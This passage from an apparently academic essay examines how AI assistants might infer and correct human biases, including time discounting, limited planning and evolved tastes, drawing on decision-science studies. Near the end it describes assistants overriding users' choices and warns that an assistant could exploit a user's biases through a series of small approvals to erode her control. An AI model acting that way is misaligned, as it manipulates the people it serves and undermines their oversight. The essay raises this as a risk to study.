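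$$f(\lambda)=\frac{1}{k}\,e^{-\lambda/k}$$

To find the chance that the reward survives, she averages over all the rates it might have:

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}\,e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{\frac{1}{k}+t}=\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

Among many such promises, the unreliable ones mostly fail early. Those that last a year are mostly safe, so the next month carries less risk than the first one did. With $k$ at 0.05, the holiday has a 62.5% chance of still being on offer after twelve months, so its expected value is 62.5% of 100, or 62.5. She reaches that figure by allowing for the risk that the promise will fail.

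If the risk is real and the assistant knows no more about the employer than she does, it should respect her choice, because it will also get 62.5 however much it computes. But suppose it has seen the company's accounts and its record on such promises, and knows the rate is 1% a month. The longer holiday is then worth $100e^{-0.12}$, or about 88.7, and she would do better to wait.

The opening section's simple rule, to respect choices that have an environmental cause, therefore needs a condition. Her doubt about the employer was sensible given what she knew, but an assistant that knows the environment better can still improve on her choice, usually just by informing her. Waiting is better at any rate below about 3% a month, and her own beliefs imply a 45% chance that the true rate is that low, so she would have good reason to want the information before deciding. The information could also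 count against waiting, if the accounts showed that the company was about to close.

Some evidence suggests that people do think about delay in this way. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* (2007) divides Sozou's theory into two assumptions: the probability that people assign to getting a reward falls hyperbolically with delay, and they value the reward at its expected value. Story and colleagues report that Takahashi and colleagues found the hyperbolic fall and found that people whose confidence fell faster discounted more steeply. The second finding is a correlation, and people who dislike waiting might also be more inclined to doubt that they will get the reward.

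Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, raise a more serious objection. Sozou's theory explains why a person might be more patient when choosing between distant rewards than between near ones, but not why she would change her mind about the same two rewards as they approach, and it predicts the opposite. Suppose she plans to take the longer trip in 36 months rather than the short one in 24, and after 24 months both offers still stand. She has learned that the employer is fairly reliable, so her average estimate of the hazard rate should fall from 5% a month to about 2.3%. The longer trip, now a year off, is worth 78.6 to her, and she should keep to her plan unless she has some other reason to switch.

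Dasgupta and Maskin explain preference reversals by uncertainty about when rewards will arrive. Suppose a blackbird can watch only one of two bushes, a raspberry or a blackberry. The blackberries are the better meal and will probably ripen later, though either fruit might ripen early. With each day that passes without ripe fruit, the chance of an early meal shrinks, and the bird loses more at the blackberry bush because the meal there is bigger. The bird therefore gains by watching the blackberries first and switching to the raspberries as their usual ripening date approaches. In this model, switching is good foraging, but the same urge could mislead an animal or person whose rewards arrive on a different kind of schedule.

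### A patient person with a blurred view

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) derives hyperbolic discounting without assuming any risk. The person in the model is perfectly patient, but she imagines the value of distant rewards less accurately than the value of near ones.

Let $u$ be the true value of the reward. When she pictures it, she gets a noisy impression $s=u+\varepsilon$. The noise $\varepsilon$ is zero on average, and its variance grows in proportion to the delay, so it equals $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 t$. She also knows roughly what rewards of this kind are worth: their values have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_u^2$. If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule gives her best estimate:

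$$\mu+D(t)\,(s-\mu),\qquad D(t)=\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2 t}=\frac{1}{1+\alpha t},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_u^2}$$

The blurrier her impression, the less weight she gives it and the closer her estimate stays to the typical value. If the typical value is zero, her estimates of a reward worth $u$ average $u/(1+\alpha t)$, which is the same hyperbola with $\alpha$ in place of $k$. With $\alpha$ at 0.05 per month, she values the longer holiday at 62.5 on average and usually takes the short one.

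She doesn't always take the short trip, because her impression varies. If values of this kind have a standard deviation of 50, she would take it about 62% of the time and wait otherwise.

The result depends on the typical value being near zero. Gabaix and Laibson argue that this is a natural benchmark, since good and bad events are both common and even pleasant events take time that could be spent on something else. This seems doubtful for holidays. If the typical holiday is worth 40, her average estimate of the longer trip is 77.5 and she waits. She would also overestimate a dull trip worth only 10, valuing it at about 21 from a year away. Imprecise foresight moves her estimates towards the typical value, which looks like impatience only when the later reward is better than usual.

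Gabaix and Laibson compare her to a driver who sees a distant pothole. She would lose 2 units of utility by steering round it, and will lose 4 by hitting it. Most potholes are small and she can't see this one clearly, so on average she expects a loss of 1.3 and drives on. Nobody would conclude that she didn't care what happened to her car a few seconds later. A passenger who can see the pothole more clearly should warn her.

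Likewise, an assistant that can improve her forecast should do so. With a perfect forecast she would value the longer holiday at 100, but a partial improvement also helps. Cutting the variance of the noise by 30% raises her average estimate to just over 70. Gabaix and Laibson conclude that this kind of discounting is no guide to what is good for people, since it would vanish if they were fully informed. That seems right within their model, but an assistant can't assume that a better forecast will favour waiting. It might show that the longer trip is worth only 50 to her because it falls in the rainy season. The assistant also needs to forecast better than she does, and although it may know far more about the resort, she may know more about what she enjoys on holiday.

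### Caring more about the present, or having a use for the reward now

She may also be quite sure that the longer holiday will happen, and picture it well, but still prefer to go now. In that case, a benefit of 100 next year is worth 62.5 to her today, and facts about the employer or the resort won't change that. If she discounts exponentially, she will make the same comparison whenever someone asks her, and it is hard to see what mistake an assistant would correct.

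If she discounts hyperbolically, she prefers the longer trip when the choice is two years away but the short one on the day, and an assistant can't respect both preferences. It has better grounds for siding with the earlier plan if she has asked for help keeping to it, as people do when they put savings into Christmas accounts that make the money hard to withdraw. If she never asked anyone to enforce the plan, holding her to it would be overriding her.

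Impatience can also come from what a person could do with an early reward. If the rewards were money and she used the 70 to pay off a debt that charged simple interest of 5% a month, she would be 112 better off after a year, compared with 100 if she waited. Story and colleagues show that simple interest also produces the hyperbola. They also describe a lawyer, paid by the hour on weekdays, who might buy a quick sandwich from Monday to Friday and queue for a better lunch at the weekend. An observer who recorded only the lunches would think the lawyer became more patient every Saturday. These causes are environmental, and an assistant could check them by asking about the debt or looking at the calendar.

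### Marshmallows and broken promises

The best-known test of patience offers a child one marshmallow now or two if she can wait. In earlier studies, children waited about six minutes on average, and those who waited longer later scored higher on the SAT, an American college admission test. Psychologists therefore treated waiting as a measure of self-control. But waiting only makes sense if the adult is likely to come back with the second marshmallow. In *Rational snacking*, Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) tested whether children take this into account.

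Twenty-eight children, aged three to five, were randomly assigned to a reliable or an unreliable researcher. Each child first did an art project. The researcher put a jar of worn crayons on the table and said the child could use those or wait for a much better set. She then left for two and a half minutes. The jar was very hard to open, so every child waited. The reliable researcher came back with a tray of new art supplies, while the unreliable one apologized and said there weren't any after all. The researcher then did the same with a small sticker and a promise of better ones. Finally, she offered the marshmallow and left for up to 15 minutes.

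Children waited an average of 12 minutes and 2 seconds if they had seen the promises kept, and 3 minutes and 2 seconds if they had seen them broken. Nine of the 14 children in the first group lasted the full 15 minutes, compared with one of the 14 in the second. The true difference may be larger, since the researchers ended the wait at 15 minutes. The two groups seemed equally content at the start of the wait, so disappointment over the crayons probably doesn't explain the result.

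Each group had only 14 children, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But because the researchers assigned the children at random, differences in self-control are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Kidd and colleagues point out that self-control may still matter, and five of the children with the reliable researcher ate the marshmallow early.

The experiment also shows that a well-founded choice can rest on a false belief. At the end, the researchers gave every child in both groups three more marshmallows, whether or not the child had waited. The children had no way of knowing this, but an adviser who knew could have told them that they would lose nothing by eating the first marshmallow at once.

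Pesch and Koenig (2018), in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, adapted the art project for 75 three- and four-year-olds and found a smaller effect. Children whose researcher kept her promises waited 734 seconds on average, and 18 of 25 lasted the full 15 minutes. When the researcher, as in the original experiment, apologized and came back with nothing, children waited 535 seconds on average, and 10 of 25 lasted the full time. The gap in average waiting time was a little over three minutes, compared with nine in the original experiment.

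A third group met a researcher who said she was keeping the best supplies for herself, then brought back another set for the children. They waited only 394 seconds on average, and seven of the 25 lasted, although they had received something for waiting during the art project. Sozou's model uses a single number for the chance that a reward vanishes, but these children seem to have cared about the researcher's intentions as well as what she delivered. Four-year-olds also waited about three minutes longer than three-year-olds, as one would expect if self-control develops with age. That difference is close to the effect of the broken promises.

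*Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?* (2025) tested five- and six-year-olds online, in a version of the task with another child as their partner. The children waited longer when their partner had promised to wait than when the partner sounded unsure.

### Telling the reasons apart

An assistant can't tell from a single choice why someone took the smaller reward, so it needs to see what happens when something else changes. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the person who chose the short holiday.

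| Reason for taking the short trip | If someone guarantees the longer trip | If its value becomes easier to foresee | As both trips draw nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown risk of losing it | She waits | No change | She becomes more patient |
| Blurred forecast | No change | She waits, if it really is better | She may switch to the short trip, but doesn't want to bind herself |
| Steady preference for the present | No change | No change | No change |
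| Hyperbolic preference for the present | No change | No change | She may switch, and may want to bind herself beforehand |

The clearest of these tests is to ask about a guaranteed reward. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) separate the effect of doubting a promise from pure time preference, which would remain even if everyone were sure of the payment. An assistant could ask, "Would you wait if the longer trip were already booked and paid for?" If she says yes, her doubts about the employer probably explain her choice, and the assistant can look into the employer's record or ask for the trip to be booked.

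Better forecasts seem to make people more patient in some settings. In one experiment that Gabaix and Laibson cite, people made more patient choices about when to do a task if they had an hour to think first. In another, older workers learned how much their US state pension would grow if they delayed claiming it, and a year later the share of them in work was four percentage points higher. Gabaix and Laibson also cite monkeys that seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly discounted them when the same delays appeared in a foraging game. The monkeys' patience can't have changed that much between tasks, so they had probably misunderstood the first one.

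The human evidence is more ambiguous, because an hour's delay could also let a temptation fade. And if blurred foresight fully explained impatience, people who know a lot about one area should be patient there but not necessarily elsewhere. Gabaix and Laibson point to studies that found only a weak link between how much a person discounts in different areas of life. But Story and colleagues cite research in which discounting of different kinds of reward was correlated and stayed stable when measured again under similar conditions, which looks more like a lasting trait.

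Reversals are weaker evidence of a self-control problem than economists often assume, because Gabaix and Laibson's patient forecaster also reverses as the nearer reward approaches and she sees it more clearly. She doesn't want to restrict her later choices, since she expects to be better informed by then. Gabaix and Laibson note that people in experiments have only a weak desire for such restrictions and will pay little or nothing for them. But a person who discounts hyperbolically and doesn't realize it won't want to restrict herself either. An assistant can therefore treat a person's request to limit her options as good evidence that she expects to be tempted, but it learns very little if she doesn't ask.

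### Inferring impatience, beliefs and wants together

An AI system that learns from behaviour usually can't run these tests and has to work from the choices it sees. The preference learner that Evans and colleagues applied to the diner's three lunches considers impatience and false beliefs alongside preferences. It uses a model of someone walking through a town to lunch, in which the value of an action $a$ at location $s$, as judged from $d$ steps earlier, is

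$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a]=\frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

The first term is the immediate utility of the action with a hyperbolic discount. The second is the expected value of everything that follows, starting from the next location $s'$ and the next action $a'$. Alice and Beth differ only in how they predict $a'$. Alice is *naive* and assumes she will weigh her options later as she weighs them now. Beth is *sophisticated* and predicts what she will actually want when she gets there.

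Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, which lets the model represent temptation. Suppose a doughnut gives 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, the café gives 0 and then 8, and $k$ is 1. The first doughnut shop is nine steps from the start. The café is thirteen steps away, and the direct route passes a second doughnut shop at step ten. From the start, the café is worth 0.53 and the first doughnut shop 0.45, so Alice sets off for the café. At the door of the second shop, the doughnut is worth 7 and the café only 1.6, so she goes in. Beth foresees that she would do the same, so she takes a detour that avoids the second shop. The detour adds two steps, which lowers the café's value from the start to 0.47, but that is still more than the first shop's 0.45.

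The learner uses this model to work backwards from behaviour, as preference learners usually do. It considers many possible walkers, who differ in their utilities, beliefs, discount rate, level of random error and type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all). In the example, Alice's walk makes sense only if the café's later benefit is between about 7 and 35. Below that range she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and above it she would have walked past the second one. A higher discount rate would shift the range, so the learner can't work out what she wants without also estimating how impatient she is.

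The learner accounts for beliefs in the same way. Suppose Beth's detour takes her past a noodle shop that has closed. She may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. If she was confident the shop was open, the learner infers that she probably likes noodles, but if she knew it was closed, her walk gives no evidence about whether she does.

Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain walks like these without telling them what the walker knew or liked. Both the people and the model favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation as explanations. For the three lunches, 54% of 50 people thought the diner preferred the café, close to the model's 0.59. But the margin of error was seven percentage points, so the result is also compatible with an even split.

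This early model has a parameter for impatience but none for an unknown hazard rate or for forecasts that get less precise further into the future. If the employee took the short holiday because she doubted her employer, the learner could attribute her choice to a high $k$, a low opinion of the longer trip, or random error, but not to her doubt. If it inferred a high $k$, it would conclude that she really preferred the longer trip and had given in to temptation. An assistant that relied on that conclusion would push her to wait for a holiday she had good reason not to count on. The model also assumes that a person's preferences are given by undiscounted utility. Someone who, on reflection, cares more about this year than next would disagree, and her choices alone couldn't prove her wrong.

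Adding the missing parameters wouldn't be enough, because a hazard, a blurred forecast or a taste for the present could each produce the value of 62.5 for the longer holiday. To tell which one it was, the learner would need to observe more than the choice. If it watched only the marshmallow part of Kidd and colleagues' experiment, it would probably infer that one group of children was much more impatient than the other. It would also have to see the art project to find out why the groups behaved differently.

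## Planning only a few steps ahead

A patient person who has all the relevant facts can still choose badly if she doesn't look far enough ahead. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Someone who has three options at each of ten steps faces 59,049 plans, so she considers only a few of them, or looks only a few steps ahead, and then acts. This is clearly an internal limit, and an AI can often plan much further. It is less clear how an assistant should use that ability. It could teach her to plan better, change the situation so that a short plan is good enough, or plan for her and advise her what to do.

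### Paying to look ahead

Planning is hard to study because, as *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* points out, nobody can observe it directly. Psychologists therefore hide the information a planner needs and record which pieces she uncovers. In the original version, called Mouselab, participants choose between gambles and click to reveal the payoffs. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021) explains that this version is no use for studying planning, because choosing one gamble has no effect on the next.

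A later version, Mouselab-MDP, hides a payoff at each location on a branching map. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a sequence of decisions.) The participant chooses a route and collects the payoffs along it, some of which may be losses. Before setting off, she can click on a location to see its payoff, for a fee that represents the effort of thinking about that step. Her clicks show how far ahead she looked, in what order, and when she stopped.

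*Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) treats the clicking as a decision problem of its own. At each moment, the person either pays to reveal one more payoff or stops and takes the route that looks best. A way of clicking therefore has the score

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\text{routes}}\sum_{n\in\text{route}}\mathbb{E}[r_n\mid b]\;-\;c\,N\Big]$$

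where $r_n$ is the payoff at location $n$, $b$ is what she knows when she stops, $c$ is the fee and $N$ is the number of clicks. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (2024) calls the strategy with the highest score resource-rational.

In an invented example, a person chooses among three routes with two stops each. The first stop on a route is worth 2 or −2 and the second is worth 20 or −20, with equal chances. She can click on a stop to see its value, and each click costs 1. If she sets off without clicking, she gets 0 on average. Clicking on one first stop raises her expected payoff by 1, which only covers the cost of the click. If she instead clicks on the final stops one at a time, sets off as soon as she finds a 20, and takes the third route unseen if the other two end in −20, she averages 13.5 after fees. Clicking on all six stops would raise her average to 15.75 before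 fees but leave her with 9.75 after them.

The best strategy here ignores the near future, looks at the far end of each route and stops searching early. That is easy to see with six stops, but *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) notes that finding the best way to click is exponentially more complex than the route problem.

### How close people come

Lieder and Griffiths report that people's planning achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, while people's steps matched those of the best strategy about 55% of the time. Both figures can be true because many departures from the best strategy do little harm. In the example, someone who finds a 20 and then needlessly checks another route loses only 1.

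A person who achieved 86% of the best score in the example would average about 11.6. She could gain another 1.9 by choosing her clicks better, with the fee unchanged. An assistant that could see every payoff for free would average 15.75, which is 2.25 more than anyone who pays for clicks can expect. In the terms of the opening section, the 1.9 is lost to plain error and the 2.25 to an internal limit. Even without an assistant, better planning habits could make up the 1.9 but not the 2.25.

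Some of the shortfall in the real experiments may not be error. Participants paid a known price for each click, but they also had to remember what they had seen and add up the payoffs, and the calculation of the best strategy leaves that effort out. Lieder and Griffiths accept that researchers have rarely measured such limits independently. People doing the task also tend to check locations in the order they would reach them, even when another order would earn more. They may do this out of bad habit or because that order is easier to keep track of.

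People adjust their planning to the task. Lieder and Griffiths say that the resource-rational analysis correctly predicted how planning strategies differ between environments, and that people settle for less as they gather more information. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) describes an experiment that combined high or low click prices with a wide or narrow range of payoffs, to show that people gradually learn how much planning is worthwhile. If an assistant sees someone plan two steps ahead, it can't assume that she is unable to plan further, because she may have learned that a third step is rarely worthwhile.

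### Teaching a better strategy

Attempts to make people more rational usually teach them logic, probability theory or expected utility. Lieder and Griffiths recommend teaching simple heuristics that make the best use of people's limited resources. A computer can search for these heuristics by working out which piece of information is worth looking at next. For gambles, the search turned up a heuristic that was new to psychologists, in which a person looks only at what each gamble pays in the most likely case and takes the first one that pays enough. In a follow-up experiment, people already used it for the kind of problem it suits best.

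In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) built a tutor on this principle. It taught people to plan in environments where immediate rewards are a poor guide to long-term ones, and gave them feedback on both how they planned and the routes they took. The tutor improved people's decisions more than conventional training did, and the benefit lasted and carried over to a harder task.

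*Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* proposes a simpler form of teaching, in which the computer turns its strategy into a decision aid that people can read. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022) also uses written aids. For the three routes above, a one-sentence aid would be enough: "Check where each route ends, and go as soon as you find a 20."

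Teaching interferes less with a person's choices than any other help in this section, because she makes them herself and can use the strategy when the assistant is absent. But it doesn't make thinking any easier, so in the example it could raise her average from 11.6 to at most 13.5. The designer also has to know what kind of problem she will face. Someone who had learned to look at the ends of routes would do badly where the large payoffs came first. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that researchers had tried these methods only on laboratory tasks with a simple, fully known structure. They add that a memory strategy designed for someone who can hold seven items in mind might be disastrous for someone who can hold four.

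### Changing the immediate rewards

*Cognitive prostheses for goal achievement* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2019) adds points to each step of a problem, without changing how people plan, so that the option with the best long-term consequences also has the best immediate reward. A person who looks only one step ahead then does as well as one who plans to the end.

The method uses a result from machine learning about which bonuses are safe to add. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most that someone can still earn from position $s$ onwards. If a step pays $r$ and takes her from $s$ to $s'$, the new reward is

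$$r' = r + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

Suppose route A pays 2 and then −20, while route B pays −2 and then 20. A person who looks one step ahead takes A and ends up with −18, although B would have given her 18. At the start, $V^*$ is 18. With the new rewards, the first step on A is worth 2 − 20 − 18 = −36 and the first step on B is worth −2 + 20 − 18 = 0, so she takes B while still looking only one step ahead. The second step on either route is worth 0, so the totals are −36 and 0, and the difference between the routes is still 36. The bonuses along any complete route add up to minus the value at the start, which is the same for every route, so they can't change which route is better overall.

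In four increasingly realistic experiments, Lieder, Chen and colleagues found that this kind of help led people to make better decisions faster, procrastinate less and finish more of their work on time. It can close both gaps in the example, because the computer looks ahead for the person, who pays no fee.

It also depends more heavily on the computer being right. To calculate $V^*$, the designer has to know what the person is trying to achieve and how her actions lead there. If a student's study planner gives points for finishing assignments, but she would rather spend the week with a sick friend, the points will steer her towards the wrong goal. She can ignore them, but they help by sparing her from looking ahead, so she is less likely to notice that the goal is wrong.

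### Making useful facts cheaper

An assistant can also make the most important facts easier to consider without changing the rewards. In *Optimal nudging*, Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020) apply this idea to *nudges*, changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. They model a nudge as a reduction in the effort that particular mental steps take, and use a computer to find the reductions that help most.

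The 150 participants chose among gambles, so the task didn't involve planning over several steps. Each round offered six gambles whose payoffs depended on the colour of a ball drawn from a machine holding 100 balls. Some payoffs were visible from the start, and others took one to four clicks to reveal, at one point per click. The computer had removed six of the 36 clicks that revealing the whole table would otherwise have taken on average. It placed these reductions at random in half the rounds and, in the other half, where a model of people's search predicted the most benefit.

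After points were deducted for clicks, participants earned 89.66 points a round with the well-placed cuts and 81.55 with the random ones. The deductions were about half a point lower with the well-placed cuts, so nearly all the gain came from choosing better gambles.

The computer knew every payoff when it placed the cuts, so it could have named the best gamble. An assistant rarely knows that much about what each outcome is worth to a person. When it does, a nudge, unlike just naming the best option, lets the person see some of the reasons for the choice, though only those the assistant has made easy to see. Callaway and colleagues point out that a designer could use the same method to steer people towards a particular option. The method would then tend to make facts easier to see if they favour that option or count against its rivals. This selection could mislead people even if each fact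 were true. They argue that having to state a nudge's aim in advance makes nudging more transparent and could let people control how others nudge them, but this safeguard works only if designers disclose the aim.

### Advice for someone whose goal is unknown

Rewards and nudges are hard to design for someone who can't say exactly what she wants. De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, give the example of an architect who knows a good design when she sees one but can't write down a formula for it. Their assistant makes suggestions such as "have you considered this?", and the user decides whether to accept them. From her decisions, it infers both what she wants and which biases affect her.

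In their model, the user first picks the best action $a$ that she can think of, with some random error. She then compares it with the suggestion $a'$ and switches with probability

$$P(a\to a')=\sigma\big(\beta\,[Q(a')-Q(a)]\big)$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability, $\beta$ is the rationality parameter of the Boltzmann model, and $Q$ is the long-term value she sees in an action. Her biases enter through $Q$, which she may calculate from a mistaken view of the problem. The assistant chooses suggestions partly for their immediate benefit and partly for what her reaction will reveal.

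De Peuter and Kaski tested this on simulated users. In one task, 75 tourists each chose among 100 attractions for a day trip. De Peuter and Kaski modelled a form of anchoring by having about half of the tourists refuse to consider adding anything more than 500 metres from their current itinerary. From the eighteenth interaction onwards, advised tourists had better trips than those whose assistant inferred their tastes and then took over all or most of the decisions. Assistants that assumed every tourist had the bias, or that none did, also performed worse than the one that inferred whether each tourist had it.

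In the other task, a simulated manager decided how much of three products to make but overestimated or underestimated demand. The managers averaged 123.7 on their own and 185.5 with advice. When an assistant made the decisions instead, it averaged 187.6 if it already knew the managers' goals, about as well as the managers did with advice. The best assistant that had to infer the goals before taking over averaged only 165.6. Advising worked better in that case, probably because the manager could reject suggestions based on a wrong guess.

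A version that could also change the trip directly did even better for the tourists and overtook all the systems without advice after eight interactions. One reason was that it could add attractions that a tourist's bias would have made her refuse, which this report calls overriding her. De Peuter and Kaski note that she then loses control and can't stop the assistant if it acts badly.

A real tourist might have a good reason to stay within 500 metres, such as a sore knee or a small child with her. The simulation models tourists' wants as their interests and their tolerance for admission prices, and counts walking only as lost time. A dislike of walking would be a hidden rationale, and the assistant could mistake it for anchoring. It would then waste a few suggestions if it can only give advice, but send her across the city if it can act. De Peuter and Kaski didn't test what happens when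 the model of the user's decision-making is wrong, though they expect that no model of a human will be perfect.

| Help | What it changes | Must the designer know the person's goal? | Who chooses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a strategy | How she plans | Only in general terms | She does, even without the assistant |
| Redesigning rewards | What each step pays now | Yes | She does, but the points favour one option |
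| Cheaper information | Which facts are easy to check | Yes, in the version tested | She does, influenced by which facts are easiest to see |
| Advice | Which options she considers | No, the assistant infers it | She does, unless the assistant can also act |

### Inferring a goal from a bad plan

An assistant that infers a person's goals has to allow for short planning, or it will treat poor results as evidence of what the person wanted. Suppose a person takes route A, with rewards of 2 and then −20, instead of route B, with rewards of −2 and then 20. Under the Boltzmann model from the opening section, with $\beta$ at 0.1, that choice has a probability of 2.7% if she compared the whole routes and 60% if she looked only at the first step. Her choice is more than 20 times as likely if she planned one step ahead.

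Alanqary and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, applied this kind of reasoning to failed plans. People watched a character try to solve puzzles, such as collecting gems from behind locked doors, and judged its goal. The character might use its only key on the wrong door and never reach the gem it wanted. An observer who assumed that the character planned well would conclude that it had wanted something else. A model that allowed for limited planning, confused goals and errors in carrying out plans matched people's judgements better than the alternatives. Like the doughnut experiments of Evans and colleagues, this study shows only how people interpret mistakes.

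Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2024), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimated how much planning each person does. Their model assumes that a person runs a planning procedure for some number of steps, her *budget*, before she acts. It uses Bayes' rule to infer her budget and her goal together. A chess player who avoids traps two moves deep but keeps falling into traps four moves deep probably has a budget between the two. Jacob and colleagues tested the model on routes through mazes, on what people meant by their words, and on moves in human chess games. It predicted behaviour at least as well as the Boltzmann model, and the budgets it inferred for chess players rose with their skill.

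A budget estimate would help an assistant decide when to speak up. It could warn the chess player about the deep trap and leave the shallow ones to her. But the estimate depends on assumptions about her goal. The traveller on route A may have looked all the way to the end and liked what the designer had scored as −20. That would explain her choice better than a short plan would. De Peuter and Kaski cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone can't always separate a person's biases from her wants. In this case, the assistant could easily show her the end of the route and see whether she changes her mind. If she doesn't, her planning budget probably wasn't the reason for her choice.

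### When good advice is too hard to check

De Peuter and Kaski's users can compare a suggestion with their own idea without spending any time or effort. In practice, checking a suggestion can be the hardest part of using it. An AI might propose a sweeping rewrite that would improve a computer program, but if the programmer would need a day to check it, she may turn it down and accept a small patch instead. An assistant that ignored the time needed for checking would infer that she disliked the rewrite.

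This problem has received less attention than inferring people's goals. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, compare their work with earlier assistants, including the 2025 system AssistanceZero. It handles large assistance problems with deep learning but, by their classification, doesn't model the user's mental limits. In their own model, the user accepts a proposal with probability

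$$P(\text{accept})=\sigma\big(\kappa\,[\Delta V-\rho\,g(d)]\big)$$

where $\Delta V$ is how much better the proposal is for her than what she has now, and $d$ is how far it departs from what she has now. The function $g$ turns that distance into a checking burden, $\rho$ sets how heavily the burden weighs on this particular user, and $\kappa$ sets how decisive she is. She is more likely to accept than reject whenever the gain exceeds the cost of checking.

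Zhu and colleagues illustrate the formula with proposals at distance $d$ that bring a gain of $d$ and a burden of $d^2$, with $\rho$ set to 0.5 and $\kappa$ to 1. At distance 1, the gain is 1, the checking cost is 0.5, and the user accepts 62% of the time. At distance 2, the gain and cost are both 2, so she accepts half the time. At distance 3, the gain is 3 but the cost is 4.5, and she accepts only 18% of the time, although this proposal would benefit her the most.

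A proposal she will probably reject can also be the best way to learn how hard checking is for her. Suppose another user finds checking easier, with a $\rho$ of 0.3. At distance 1, she accepts 62% of the time and the other user 67%, so a reply gives the assistant little evidence about which of them it is dealing with. At distance 3, she accepts 18% of the time and the other user 57%, so a reply is much more informative. At distance 6, both almost always refuse, and the assistant again learns very little.

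Zhu and colleagues measure what one reply reveals about $\rho$ by its *Fisher information*, which is high when a small change in $\rho$ would noticeably change the odds of each reply:

$$I(d)=\kappa^2\,g(d)^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of acceptance. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half, where a small change in distance hardly affects it. But $g(d)^2$ is still rising there, so a slightly more distant proposal is more informative. They prove that the peak lies where rejection is more likely than acceptance if the checking cost eventually outgrows the gain. In their example, the peak is near distance 3, where a reply carries about three times as much information as at distance 2.

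The calculation assumes the gain is known, but an assistant usually has to estimate that too. A proposal with a gain of 3 and a checking effort of 4.5 has the same 18% chance of acceptance as one that is trivial to check but would leave the user worse off by 1.5. The assistant can't tell from a single rejection which kind of proposal it made. It would have to try proposals that differ in size but not much in value, or ask the user why she refused.

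The evidence so far comes only from simulations. In one, the user wanted to reach the end of one of four branches on a map, and the assistant could make five proposals to get her there. When checking took more effort, an assistant that considered how her reply would affect its next proposal succeeded in 51.5% of 200 runs. A similar assistant that considered only the current proposal succeeded in 21.5%, and one that knew her preferences and limits from the start succeeded in 99%. When checking took less effort, looking ahead gave no advantage.

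In a second simulation, the user slightly preferred one of two destinations. An assistant that first tested her preference with a small step towards one of them got her to the one she preferred 81.5% of the time, compared with 55% for an assistant that proposed a destination at once. The average value of where she ended up rose only from 4.53 to 4.73, because the other destination was nearly as good.

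The simulated users also followed the formula that the assistant used to interpret them, which real users may not do. The formula assumes that a large proposal makes people more inclined to refuse. Some programmers instead approve a long change without reading it. For them, acceptance would be the misleading response, since it wouldn't show that they liked the change.

If the formula is roughly right, an assistant can help by dividing a large change into smaller ones. In the example, a single proposal at distance 4 has about a 2% chance of acceptance. Four successive proposals at distance 1 would reach the same place, and each has a 62% chance, because the effort of checking them adds up to 2 rather than 8. This works only if each step is an improvement in itself. The user also never judges the whole change at once, so she might approve every step and arrive at a result she would have refused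 if she had seen it at the start. De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant with an accurate model of its user could exploit her biases to weaken her control, and a series of easy approvals would be one way to do it.

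## The evolved taste for sugar and fat

Someone who has all day to plan her meals will still find cake delicious. Her taste for it doesn't come from thinking too little, so an assistant can't correct it just by thinking more. The usual explanation, ancestral mismatch, is that people inherited a liking for sugar and fat from ancestors whose food often ran short, and still have it where food is plentiful. Equation 4 allows for outdated information of this kind.

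An assistant with more computation would still arrive at the same rule if it started from the same outdated information. If it believed the next meal might be a week away, extra computation would only help it calculate more precisely how much sugar and fat to eat. To correct the rule, it would have to learn that food is now available every day.

Ancestral mismatch is a third category, which the opening section's simple rule doesn't cover. To justify correcting the taste for sugar and fat as if it were an internal limit, one would have to show both that the taste is a mismatch and that a mismatch is a mistake.

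### What a mismatch claim has to show

In *The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis*, Li, Van Vugt and Colarelli (2018) describe evolved psychological mechanisms as rules that take cues from the environment and produce behaviour. Selection kept each rule because it solved some problem of survival or reproduction better than the alternatives. If the environment changes faster than the rule can evolve, the rule may become harmful.

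For sweetness, Li and colleagues propose the rule "eat the sweetest-tasting things". Following it gave people useful carbohydrates and vitamins in a world of fruit, yams and honey, but in a supermarket it leads them to sweets and fizzy drinks. Li and colleagues call this a *hijacked* mechanism, because people prefer the new stimulus to the ones the mechanism evolved to handle.

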